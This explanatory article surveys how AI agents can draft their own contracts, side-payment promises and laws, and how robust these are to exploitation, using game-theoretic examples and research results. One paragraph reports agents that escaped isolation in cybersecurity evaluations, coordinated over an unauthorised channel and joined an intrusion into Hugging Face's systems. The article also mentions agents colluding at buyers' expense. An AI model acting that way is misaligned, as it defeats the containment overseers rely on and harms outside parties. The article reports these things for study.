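# Agent-designed institutions: AI agents that write their own contracts, mediators and laws, and whether these resist exploitation

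## What it means for agents to write their own rules

An agent-designed institution is a set of rules that AI agents propose and adopt for their own interactions. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In recent experiments, it is a language model given a goal and a set of permitted actions. The rules can be contracts that move payments between the agents, mediators that act on their behalf, or laws written as text or program code. Researchers want to know whether agents can write rules that leave them all better off, and whether those rules still work when someone tries to exploit them.

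Take two trading agents. Agent A has a cleaned data set and agent B has spare computing time, and each values what the other has more than what it would give up. Each can also cheat: A can send a corrupted file, and B can promise machine time and never release it. They act at the same moment and will never deal with each other again. Their situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of how language models behave in games of this kind, use the following payoffs, with A's listed first:

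| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agents A and B each start with 1 unit, and an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit so that the other gains 2. Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Game theorists call such an action dominant. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation would be better for both agents, giving each 2, so economists say that it Pareto-dominates mutual defection. But it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could then get 3 by defecting. A game in which each player gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated, is called a social dilemma. Recent language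 models nearly always defect in such games when nothing has changed the incentives.

Writing rules adds stages to the game, because one agent proposes a rule and another accepts or refuses it before they trade. Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for such games, since it allows outcomes that rest on empty threats. Suppose A may propose a binding split of the 4 units that mutual cooperation produces, and B has announced that it will refuse anything below 2.9. If A believes this, it offers 2.9 and keeps 1.1, which is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection without a deal. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its plan alone. But B's threat is empty, because if A offered 2, a B that cares about its payoff would accept rather than end up with 1.

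A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains an equilibrium when play starts from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out B's threat. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses subgame perfection for the same reason. Its agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Under Nash equilibrium alone, an agent could "threaten" never to clean, even under a contract that made cleaning worth its while.

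### Who writes the rules

Usually an outside designer writes the rules that AI agents follow. A platform decides which messages agents may send and what happens to agents that misbehave, or an experimenter fixes the rules before the agents arrive. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of a society, whose agents act under constraints imposed by the system or platform that hosts them. The paper also notes that one earlier simulation grew to 10,000 agents while its designers kept the governance fixed. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for the rule that best serves a designer's objective, also assumes an outside designer.

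A designer can also offer agents a ready-made type of rule and let them choose whether to use it. In a marketplace with an escrow service, for example, traders decide whether to use the escrow but have no say in how it operates. They have more freedom than under imposed rules, but somebody else still writes the rule.

Rules count as agent-designed only when the agents draft and adopt them. In the contract and mediator experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, each agent writes a proposal, the agents vote, and they play the game under the winning proposal. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives five agents a simulated fishery and lets them write laws as short Python programs, which can change catch limits, move money between accounts or expel a member. Rehm notes that in most earlier work on such commons, the experimenter had chosen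 the institution or set its bounds.

Agents that write their own rules still do so under rules set by people outside the group. Tewolde and colleagues chose the voting method, for example, and Rehm's software rejects any law that would create money from nothing. The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished constitutional rules, which determine who holds authority, from collective-choice rules and from operational rules, which govern everyday dealings. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies her distinction to AI agents. In the experiments so far, agents mostly write the operational rules and humans keep control of the constitutional ones. A claim that agents "governed themselves" should therefore specify which kind of rules they controlled.

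### From draft to amendment

Making a rule takes five steps, and arrangements that look alike often differ in how they handle one of them.

**Drafting** is the first step. The agent that writes the text is the proposer, and it matters who fills this role. Christoffersen and colleagues assign it to one designated agent, while Tewolde and colleagues let every agent submit a draft.

**Ratification** is the step at which agents accept or vote in a proposed rule. Two procedures that both look like consent can protect agents very differently. Under the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, any agent can veto, so an agent that would rather have no contract can ensure there is none. Rehm's fishing agents decide by majority, which can bind a member who voted no, even to its own expulsion.

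**Enforcement** means whatever makes an adopted rule take effect, such as program code, an escrow account, a penalty or a court. Much of the theory assumes that rules are enforced. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, a signed contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so they cannot break it. Two real traders would need somebody to hold the deposit. If nothing enforces an agreement, the payoffs in the table don't change and defecting stays dominant, which is why Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding talk off their list of mechanisms that can resolve a social dilemma. A lack of enforcement is easy to overlook when the text looks like law. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents draft a constitution for themselves, including rules on copying agents and on self-modification. The paper describes the task as highly symbolic. It can reveal the values that models put into a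 text, but not whether anyone would obey it.

**Use** is what agents do once a rule is in force. They can generally still take any action they could take before. An agent can sign a contract, defect and pay the penalty, or it can vote for a mediator and then decline to hand over its decision.

Most experiments leave out the **amendment** step. The contracts in *CoopEval* apply to one play of the game and then expire. The laws in Rehm's experiment run again every round, for up to twelve rounds, and the agents may propose new ones as the fishery changes.

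### Five questions about robustness

A rule is robust to the degree that it still produces good results when its drafters are selfish, its participants are hostile or conditions change. Robustness covers at least five separate questions, and a favorable answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

A rule can add a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that whenever some outcome beats a Nash equilibrium for every player, contracts and mediators can support the better payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium. They also note that the theorem does not exclude worse results, since everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. If a contract needs both signatures and B is going to withhold its own, A loses nothing by withholding too. Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own procedure. With one proposer and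 a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. Whether bad equilibria survive therefore depends on seemingly minor details of the procedure.

Even a perfectly efficient contract can give all the gains to the agent that proposes it. Suppose A can make B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B gets 1 without a deal, so A can offer slightly more than 1 and keep almost 3 of the 4 units. Christoffersen and colleagues say much the same about their own theorem, where the proposer gets the whole improvement and the other agents end up indifferent between signing and not signing. A's share is then about what it would have made by cheating a trusting partner. B gets about 1 instead of the 0 a cheated partner would get, but gains almost nothing over mutual defection.

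The reasoning above assumes that every agent wants more for itself. A saboteur may instead accept a loss in order to hurt the others, or may block the rule-making itself by voting down every useful proposal. Equilibrium results that assume self-interest don't show that the arrangement can withstand such an agent. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points, so their results are evidence about selfish agents only. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests the harder case by releasing attackers, themselves language models with prompts tuned for the purpose, into a simulated marketplace.

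An incomplete contract is one whose terms do not distinguish all the situations that matter. If A and B agree that B pays on receipt of a file, and the contract doesn't cover files that are intact but out of date, A can deliver a useless file from three years ago and still be paid. A rule that was adequate when the agents wrote it can also fail when conditions change. Rehm's agents did better with self-made laws than without them while fish were plentiful, but the laws gave no clear advantage once the lake could not feed all the agents.

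Does the agreement harm outsiders? If the two traders are instead two sellers, "cooperate" can mean keeping prices high. A contract that fines whichever seller undercuts the other has the same form as one that fines a cheating trader. It could have a single equilibrium, split the gain evenly, withstand saboteurs and cover every contingency, while buyers fund the whole gain through higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues give this warning about their own work, because agents who cooperate while disregarding everyone else may be colluding. The other four questions would not reveal the problem, because they concern only the parties to the agreement.

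### Where the idea comes from

Economists were interested in rules that the affected parties make for themselves long before AI agents existed. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, treated harm as two-sided. In his best-known case, which Teaching American History reprints, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Stopping the cattle harms the rancher, just as letting them roam harms the farmer. Suppose the farmer would make a profit of 2 dollars from a strip of land where the cattle would do 3 dollars of damage, and the rancher is liable for that damage. If the rancher pays the farmer between 2 and 3 dollars to leave the strip unplanted, both are better off, and they can agree on an amount without a regulator. This is a side payment, a transfer that one party promises another on condition of a certain action.

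Later economists turned the argument into the Coase theorem, which holds that people would negotiate efficient solutions to such problems if there were no transaction costs. Medema (2021), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, regards the usual story of the theorem's origin as full of myth. The theorem depends mainly on the absence of transaction costs, but this does not guarantee efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which players make binding offers of side payments before play starts. They found that the results are not always efficient, even when players have full information and there are no transaction costs. This is a reason to doubt that capable agents will solve such problems simply by bargaining.

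Ostrom studied the question both in the field and in the laboratory. *Governing the Commons* (1990) shows how communities sustain cooperation over a shared resource through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and settling disputes. Her work focuses on maintaining an arrangement over years rather than striking one good bargain, and the steps of enforcement and amendment come mostly from this line of research.

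Interest rose in 2026 partly because a language model can read a description of a game it has never encountered and draft a contract for it, whereas, as Tewolde and colleagues note, researchers had to build earlier software agents for one mechanism at a time. Alarm also contributed. Törnberg opens with a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation in its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their working rules grew out of their interaction, without the need for a formal proposal, and served ends that nobody had authorised.

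Törnberg concludes that institutional design should become a distinct focus of AI research. He offers seven principles:

- tie access to collective benefits to contributions;
- keep authority accountable and open to challenge;
- separate functions that call for different standards of judgment;
- protect independent opinions;
- reward criticism and correction;
- leave collective purposes to humans;
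- revise the rules in the light of their results.

He wants researchers to test such principles by running matched populations of agents under different rules. His example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that he designed and runs, with a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions. The paper reports no experimental results and mainly discusses rules that people write for agents. It treats the rules that agents develop among themselves largely as something to monitor, which is a reasonable reading of the events of July but leaves open whether agents could also write good rules.

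*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that the familiar institutions may be a small sample of the possible ones. Auctions, sales and service contracts all developed among humans, who cannot copy their skills and who each remain one person. AI agents don't have these limits. The paper proposes a provisional chart that records features of any institution, such as who holds which position, who owns and owes what, who learns what, and how payment is settled.

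An illustrative simulation copies an agent's planning skill under three sets of rules. In the first, the copy becomes a new supplier that owns the skill and earns the fee. In the second, the copy is licensed capacity, so a temporary worker with no account does the job and the original owner is paid. In the third, the copy becomes a successor that inherits the original's standing commitment but not its balance. All 64 tasks ran identically in the three versions, down to the completion times, but the rules changed who owned the copy, who owed the work and who collected the money.

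In the trading example, if A signs a contract to deliver data and then copies itself, wording borrowed from human contracts may not make clear which copy has to deliver it. Gurney and Morstatter say that their simulation has no bearing on incentives, equilibrium or efficiency, and one of their open questions is which institutions would survive adversarial participants.

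## Contracts that make cooperation pay

The traders can escape their dilemma by signing a contract that makes cheating unprofitable. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), later retitled *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, showed how selfish agents could agree on one. The journal version (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) also covers agents that see only part of what happens.

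Their scheme, called formal contracting, adds two moves before the game. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. If they all accept, the contract changes the game's payoffs. If anyone rejects it, the agents play the original game.

### The transfer rule

A contract here is a transfer rule. For everything that could happen in the game, it lists how much each agent receives or pays. Take a game with n agents, and write s for the current state of the world (how dirty the river is, for example) and a for the actions that all the agents choose. The contract θ gives agent i the amount θᵢ(s, a), which is positive if the agent receives money and negative if it pays. These amounts must cancel out:

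θ₁(s, a) + θ₂(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0, for every s and every a.

If agent i's original reward is rᵢ(s, a), its reward under the contract is rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a). The θ terms sum to zero across all the agents, so the contract, unlike a subsidy, brings in no outside money, and any given behaviour produces the same total reward as before. A contract can therefore raise the total only by changing how the agents behave.

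### Two contracts for the traders

Suppose agent A proposes this contract: an agent that defects while the other cooperates pays the other 2. Nobody pays anything otherwise. With A's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Without the fine, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either a cooperator or a defector, so any fine above 1 is enough. If both agents respond to these incentives, neither pays the fine.

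But A can write a contract that is better for itself by keeping the fine and adding a fee of 0.9, which B pays A when both cooperate.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2.9, 1.1 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is still dominant for both agents, though when A cooperates, B earns only slightly more by cooperating (1.1) than by defecting (1). Their combined payoff is still 4. B would prefer the version without the fee, but it is not on offer. If B refuses to sign, both agents defect and B earns 1, so B does better by signing.

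The fine changes what the agents do, and the fee divides the gain between them. A can raise the fee to at most 1, where B earns the same as it would without a contract. A larger fine would not let A charge more, because B can always refuse to sign.

### Why a selfish proposer wants a large total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma to Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions change the state. If the agents can observe everything and the available contracts are rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning that the agents' original rewards add up to the largest possible total. That total doesn't include effects on anyone outside the game.

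We can see why by working backwards from B's answer. B earns 1 if it refuses, so it will sign any contract that it expects to give it more than 1. At exactly 1 it is indifferent, and in equilibrium it signs. (If it refused at exactly 1, A would have no best offer, because A could always gain by lowering any offer above 1 a little closer to 1.) Since the transfers cancel out, A receives everything that B doesn't. A can therefore earn at most the total minus 1. A can't change that 1, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

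Even if A is selfish, its best choice is the contract that produces the largest total for the two agents. If both cooperate, the total is 4, and A can keep 3 and leave B with 1. If A defects and B cooperates, A earns 3 before any transfer and B earns 0. B would refuse to sign that contract unless A paid it 1, which would leave A with 2.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Let W* be the largest possible total payoff and vⱼ be what agent j earns without a contract. If the contract space is rich enough, the proposer can offer a contract that fines any departure from the behaviour that achieves W* and leaves every other agent just willing to sign. The proposer then earns W* minus the sum of the others' vⱼ. A contract with a lower total would earn the proposer less, so the proposer would not offer one in equilibrium.

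The proof depends on the proposer collecting the whole gain from cooperation, which gives it a reason to care about the total but also makes the result very unequal. Its advantage grows with the size of the group. If ten agents would earn 1 each without a contract and 2 each with full cooperation, the proposer can end up with 11 while the other nine stay at 1. Tossing a coin for the right to propose would give each of the two traders an even chance of 3 or 1, making them equal in expectation, but the final split would be just as unequal.

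### What the theorem needs

**Full observation.** The agents must see the state and one another's actions, and the contract must detect any departure from the agreed behaviour. This requirement would be hard for the traders to meet, because B may not discover for weeks that A's file is corrupted.

Suppose the contract catches a lone defector 40 percent of the time. A fine of 2 then costs the defector only 0.8 on average, less than the 1 it gains by defecting, so both agents defect again. A fine of 3 would cost 1.2 on average and restore cooperation. Larger fines can make up for weak detection, but only if the defector can pay them. They also cost honest agents more when the system wrongly accuses them.

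For agents that see only part of the game, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare. This supports giving agents more ways to write a contract, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best outcome.

The model assumes **certain enforcement**, but neither trader can deposit the fine of 2 in advance, because each needs its 1 unit to cooperate. The enforcer would have to take the fine afterwards, from the 3 units that a successful cheat ends up with. If the cheat has already moved them out of reach, the enforcer can't collect the fine. An agent that expects to get away with this will sign the contract and then defect.

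**An expressive contract space.** If the agents may write only fines of 0.5 or less, no fine will make the traders cooperate. The theorem avoids this by allowing a very large set of contracts, potentially with a separate payment for each combination of state and actions. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that specifying payments in this much detail adds computational and strategic complexity. Ten agents with eight possible actions each have more than a billion joint actions in every state. Any contract short enough to write down will treat many of those cases alike, even though some may differ in ways that matter.

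Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the result fails once two agents can propose. The argument above relies on a lone proposer, who gains from every increase in the total, whereas agents that offer payments at the same time each care about their own share of it.

When the other agents answer also matters. If two of them answer at the same time, each may refuse because it expects the other to refuse. If they answer in turn, the last agent knows that the contract depends on its answer, and will sign if it gains from the contract.

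Full observation and guaranteed enforcement seem the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. A platform can decide who proposes contracts and which ones it will accept, but it can't always tell whether a data file is good.

### Training agents to use contracts

Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents have already worked out what every contract would lead to. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn this through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. These experiments were done before language-model agents became the usual test subjects. The agents learned each game from scratch and did not write any text. The researchers fixed the general form of the contract, and the proposer filled in terms such as how much the others would pay an agent for cleaning the river.

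Some of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, lasted a single move. In the public goods game, agents pay into a common pot that grows and is then split equally, so each would rather let the others pay. The longer games simulated pollution, a shared resource and traffic. The pollution game is Cleanup, the one with the apples and the dirty river. In Harvest, the shared-resource game, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking can strip the whole orchard. In the traffic game, cars have to merge on a road they share with an ambulance.

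The researchers compared contracting with three alternatives:

- **Separate training**, in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward and has no contracts. This shows how bad the dilemma is.
- **Joint training**, in which a single controller chooses everyone's actions and maximises the total. There is no conflict of interest here, but the controller has to learn a much larger problem.
- **Gifting**, in which agents can hand some of their reward to one another during play. Nothing binds the recipient to do anything in return, so a selfish agent has little reason to give.

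Agents with contracts achieved higher total rewards than selfish agents without them. *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen's 2024 master's-level account of the same programme at MIT, reports this for both the prisoner's dilemma and more complex simulations such as pollution management. The conference paper gives learning curves but no table of scores, so it is better evidence that contracts help than of how much.

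Learning to contract is difficult even when a good contract is available. An agent has to judge a contract by what happens under it, and early in training no agent has learned how to behave under any contract. In the trading game, suppose both agents are still choosing at random, and B compares the contract that includes the fine and the fee with having no contract. Under the contract, B's four possible payoffs are 1.1, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.275. Without a contract they are 2, 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1.5, so B learns to refuse the contract.

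After refusing, the agents practise the original game, learn to defect and end up with 1 each. B would now do better to sign, but it has stopped signing, so it gets no experience that would correct its mistake.

Christoffersen and colleagues deal with this by separating the two things the agents have to learn. Their method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), has two phases. In the first, the training program imposes randomly chosen contracts on the agents, who see which contract applies and learn how to play under it. Each contract changes what an agent is trying to maximise, so the method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one system learns to pursue many goals.

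In the second phase, the agents keep the behaviour they have learned and train only on proposing and accepting contracts. B now has a sound estimate of what the contract is worth, so it compares 1.1 with 1 and signs.

MOCA makes exploration easier, but it still has to cover the possible contracts well enough for the agents to learn about them. This is manageable when a contract is a single number, and much harder when it can attach a different payment to each of a billion joint actions. A rich contract space suits the theorem but is harder to learn, so Haupt and colleagues treat its design as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In these experiments people chose the contract space, so the agents designed less of their institution than the word "contract" might suggest.

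### What later work added

Christoffersen's thesis leaves larger problems with more agents to future work. One difficulty is that a contract's terms affect how easily agents can learn under it, so a contract that is good in theory may do badly because the agents never learn to use it. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studied this in Cleanup, using contracts that set the number of extra agents to recruit and a tax on the harvest. With five additional agents and a high tax, learning was slower and more erratic. The tax reduces the harvesters' reward, which gives them a weaker signal about which actions work. Extra agents also made it harder to learn a best response, which the paper attributes to the game having several equilibria.

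*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sought firmer guarantees in a simpler setting, where one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act in its interest over a series of steps. Once one party's behaviour is fixed, the other faces an ordinary decision problem with no strategic opponent. The method therefore optimises the two in turn, and for a task of T steps it finds a subgame perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Agents that have learned imperfectly may depart from the intended behaviour when the incentive is slight, so the paper proposes a small extra payment. In the trading example, a cautious A might settle for 2.8 and leave B with 1.2, so that a small error in B's estimates would not prevent the deal.

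Other research measures how much reward agents would have to share to make a dilemma go away. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends this measure from simple matrix games to games too complex to solve exactly. In the trading game, suppose each agent keeps a share k of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. Cheating a cooperator then brings 3k, while cooperating brings 2, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once k falls below two thirds. The same threshold applies against a defector. Each trader would therefore have to give away just over a third of what it earns. This arrangement is far easier to specify than a full transfer rule because it needs only one number and no record of who did what, though somebody still has to measure the rewards.

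In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) let language-model agents make contracts with each other in the video game Minecraft, and found preliminary evidence that contracting improved the results. In one transcript, an agent called Glitch proposes a contract that would leave it with 41 emeralds and its partner with 37. The partner accepts, reasoning that the split is close to even and that Glitch deserves a little more for the extra work of mining diamonds.

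That differs considerably from a proposer who takes everything above the other side's refusal payoff. A single transcript is weak evidence about how language models bargain, and models trained or instructed to maximise their own points may bargain harder. Still, the partner in Yocum and colleagues' transcript judged the offer by effort and fairness, neither of which appears in the theorem. The later experiments of Tewolde and colleagues depart from the theorem in another way, because no agent has the sole right to propose.

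## When every agent can offer payments

The single-proposer theorem assumes that one agent has the sole right to draft. Often no agent has that right, and any agent can promise money to any other. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) asked what selfish players would do when all of them can make such promises.

Their model has two stages. In the first, all players simultaneously make binding promises to pay one another amounts that can depend on everyone's actions, including the payer's own. In the second, the players see all the promises and choose their actions in the altered game. Game theorists call such a first stage pre-play negotiation, although the players in this model don't negotiate, because each commits alone and no recipient can refuse a payment.

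When every agent can offer payments, the result can be inefficient even if the agents have full information, promises cost nothing to make and enforcement is certain. Some games have an efficient equilibrium that disappears once the agents can promise payments.

### How a promise can undo cooperation

Their example is a small public goods game. Agents A and B can each contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the free-rider gets 4.

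| | B contributes | B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A free-rides** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without promises neither agent contributes.

Some promises would make both agents contribute. Free-riding on a contributor brings 4 instead of 2. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 if it free-rides while the other contributes. A free-rider then ends up with 2, the same as if it had contributed, so both contributing is an equilibrium of the altered game, and in that equilibrium neither agent has to pay.

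But the agents also choose their promises, and A can do better with different ones. It cuts its own fine to 1.5, a figure from Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, who analyses the same game. It also promises to hand back the 2 that B would owe for free-riding, which cancels B's promise. The game becomes:

| | B contributes | B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
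| **A free-rides** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A now earns more by free-riding, whatever B does. B can see this, so it contributes alone, which earns it 0.5 rather than the 0 it would get by not contributing. A ends up with 2.5 instead of 2, while their combined earnings fall from 4 to 3.

A gains because it doesn't have to compensate B for the loss of cooperation. Once A has committed to free-riding, cooperation is no longer available to B, and any payment above 1 is enough to make B contribute alone.

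B cannot prevent this by making different promises. Whatever B promises, A can promise to return it in every case, which restores the original game, and also promise to pay B just over 1 if B alone contributes. A can therefore always get nearly 3, and so can B. Since the two can never have more than 4 between them, at least one always has a reason to change its promises, so no definite pair of promises is stable in this game.

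The two traders with their data and computing time fare better. A trader that cheats a cooperating partner earns 3, but keeping the partner cooperating would require a payment of just over 1, which leaves the cheater with slightly less than the 2 it earns by being honest. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) opens with the same game, with every payoff 2 lower. If each player promises the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. So whether promises help depends on the payoffs, even among prisoner's dilemmas. Jackson and Wilkie work out which games are safe. These include some versions of the overused commons and of price competition between sellers (where "efficient" means best for the sellers), but not voluntary contributions to a public good.

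Geffner and colleagues also show how an agent can use a promise to spoil a good equilibrium. In their version of the game of Chicken, A and B each choose whether to swerve or drive straight. If A swerves and B goes straight, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if neither does. The best outcome, with a total of 3, is already an equilibrium. Now suppose A promises to pay B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight, and B promises nothing. The promise commits A to going straight, because A now does better that way whatever B does. B knows this and swerves. A gets 2 instead of 1, B gets 0 instead of 2, and A never pays the 20.

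### Three or more agents

The results are better in larger groups. According to Yamada's summary of Jackson and Wilkie's result, every efficient combination of actions is part of some equilibrium when there are three or more players. The two-player argument suggests why. With two players, A could cancel B's promise to pay A by sending the money back. If B promises money to a third agent, A can reimburse B but can't take the money from the third agent, so A can't restore the original game by itself.

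This is a claim about what is possible, since the same game may also have bad equilibria. Yamada also points out that the result assumes players can promise money they don't have. An agent with 2 units in its account can't credibly promise 20, and a platform that demands deposits would rule out many of the promises in these proofs.

### Why a single proposer does better

The single-proposer theorem assumes complete information and certain enforcement too, yet promises optimal results. The two findings are compatible because the procedures differ.

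In the public-good game, if only A can propose a contract, A would have both agents contribute and charge B a payment of 2. B would then get 0, the same as without a contract, and A would get the whole joint payoff of 4, which is more than A could get if only B contributed.

Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, A can promise its own money but can't charge B. A can't get more than 2 from mutual cooperation unless B offers to pay it, so it tries to gain by free-riding instead. Letting A write payments from B's account into a contract is acceptable because B has the right to refuse.

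A lone proposer needs a wide range of contracts to reach the best outcome, but players who make promises simultaneously can use a wide range against each other. Earlier economists had found that matching schemes, in which a donor tops up other people's donations, could fund public goods efficiently. Jackson and Wilkie attribute this result to the narrow range of promises those models allowed, and show that players who can make other promises will want to.

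If A and B could promise only a flat reward for the other's contribution, regardless of their own actions, rewards of 2 each could sustain cooperation. If A cut its reward, B would free-ride, but A would still contribute to earn B's reward and end up with 1. A's deviation above was profitable only because its promise depended on A's own free-riding.

### Promises that need acceptance

Yamada shows that letting agents refuse payments isn't enough to fix this when an agent's decision to accept depends only on the actions that follow. For the fine of 2 to deter A, B has to accept money from A when A free-rides. B then also accepts if A replaces the fine with a payment of 1.5. A refuses everything B offers, free-rides and gets 2.5, as before.

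Acceptance works when agents can make it depend on the offers. For example, B announces that it will accept A's promise only if the fine is exactly 2. If A offers 1.5 and also refuses B's payments, they play the original game, where neither contributes and A gets 0. Yamada proves that, for two players, any actions with the largest total payoff can be part of an equilibrium this way, provided the original game has pure equilibria (ones in which nobody randomises) that give the players no more than their target payoffs. In his version for larger groups, the payments also depend on everybody accepting. Both versions can work even if no agent may promise more than it earns.

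But they only make a good outcome possible. If A and B both announce that they will refuse every payment, neither can change anything by making a better offer, and the original dilemma remains.

Geffner and colleagues describe a simpler safeguard, which they call a rollback. After seeing all the promises, the players vote on whether to keep them, and a single vote against cancels them all. A rollback can support every division of the largest total payoff that leaves each player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. They consider it unrealistic in general because it lets players cancel one another's binding contracts. It seems more realistic on a platform that holds promises in escrow until everyone has confirmed them.

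### Taking turns

Agents could also take turns making offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* (Yamada, 2005) examines which efficient equilibria of a two-player game survive when the players can alternate offers, and reports "more efficiency of a certain type" than when offers are simultaneous. The result concerns games that already have an efficient equilibrium, which a prisoner's dilemma lacks.

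Making promises in turn can still help in the public-good game. Suppose A makes its promises first, then B, and then both choose whether to contribute. A promises to pay B 1 if both contribute, and 3.1 if A free-rides while B contributes. B then promises to pay A 1.1 if B free-rides while A contributes. If both contribute, A gets 1 and B gets 3 after payments. A would get only 0.9 by free-riding on B, and B only 2.9 by free-riding on A, so both contribute.

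B has no better reply, because cancelling A's promises and paying A to contribute alone would leave B with just under 3. A would have done worse by promising nothing, since B would then have paid A barely enough to make A contribute alone, leaving A with almost 0.

The agents reach the full total of 4, but B gets three quarters of it because B made the last offer. If there were a third turn, A could reply and would be in the stronger position. Jackson and Wilkie consider their analysis fairly robust to the timing of offers, so we can't assume that turn-taking solves the problem in general.

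### Small steps

Geffner and colleagues limit how much a player can promise at once. In each round, every player can add promises of at most a small amount δ for each outcome. The money can go to another player or be destroyed. The players then see the new promises and vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

The cap prevents A from making a sudden large promise that changes what B will do. Suppose the cap is 0.25 per round, and in every round both agents raise by that amount the fine they would pay for free-riding on the other's contribution. The fine is destroyed instead of going to the other agent. After nine rounds the fine is 2.25, so a free-rider would get 1.75, less than the 2 each agent gets when both contribute, and both contribute.

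If A departs from the plan in any round, B votes to stop and neither contributes. A can't prevent this with one last promise, because B would lose 1 by contributing alone and A can offer at most 0.25 to cover that loss. Both agents therefore stick to the plan and get 2 each.

It matters that the fines are destroyed, because if A paid its fine to B instead, B would be willing to contribute alone once the fine passed 1. A could then end the promising when the fine reached 1.25, free-ride, and hope to get 2.75.

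Small steps can also protect an agent that needs compensation. In another example, players A and B can each stay or switch. If both stay, each gets 0. If both switch, A gets 10 and B loses 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2.

With a single round of promises, A would offer B only 1 for switching. B would then lose 2 whether it switched with A or stayed behind, so both switching would be an equilibrium, though it would leave B worse off than if neither had switched. Under the staged procedure, A can promise 1 in each of six rounds, after which both switch, with A getting 4 and B getting 3. If A stops adding payments early, B ends the process and both stay.

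The general theorem covers any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes in the payoffs. Suppose a division of the largest possible total payoff gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does. Then, for some cap δ, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium with those payoffs. A smaller cap requires more rounds.

The theorem can fail if a player is exactly indifferent between two actions in the original equilibrium. In one counterexample, the fallback gives both players 5 and the best outcome gives both 6. One player can remove the fallback by promising a tiny payment and destroying an equally tiny amount. That player then gets at least 9, while the other gets about 2.

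Geffner and colleagues note that players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. For instance, both players could vote to stop in the first round and then free-ride. The researchers expect rational players to avoid this, and suggest that players agree on a default division of the gains so that disputes over shares don't block a deal.

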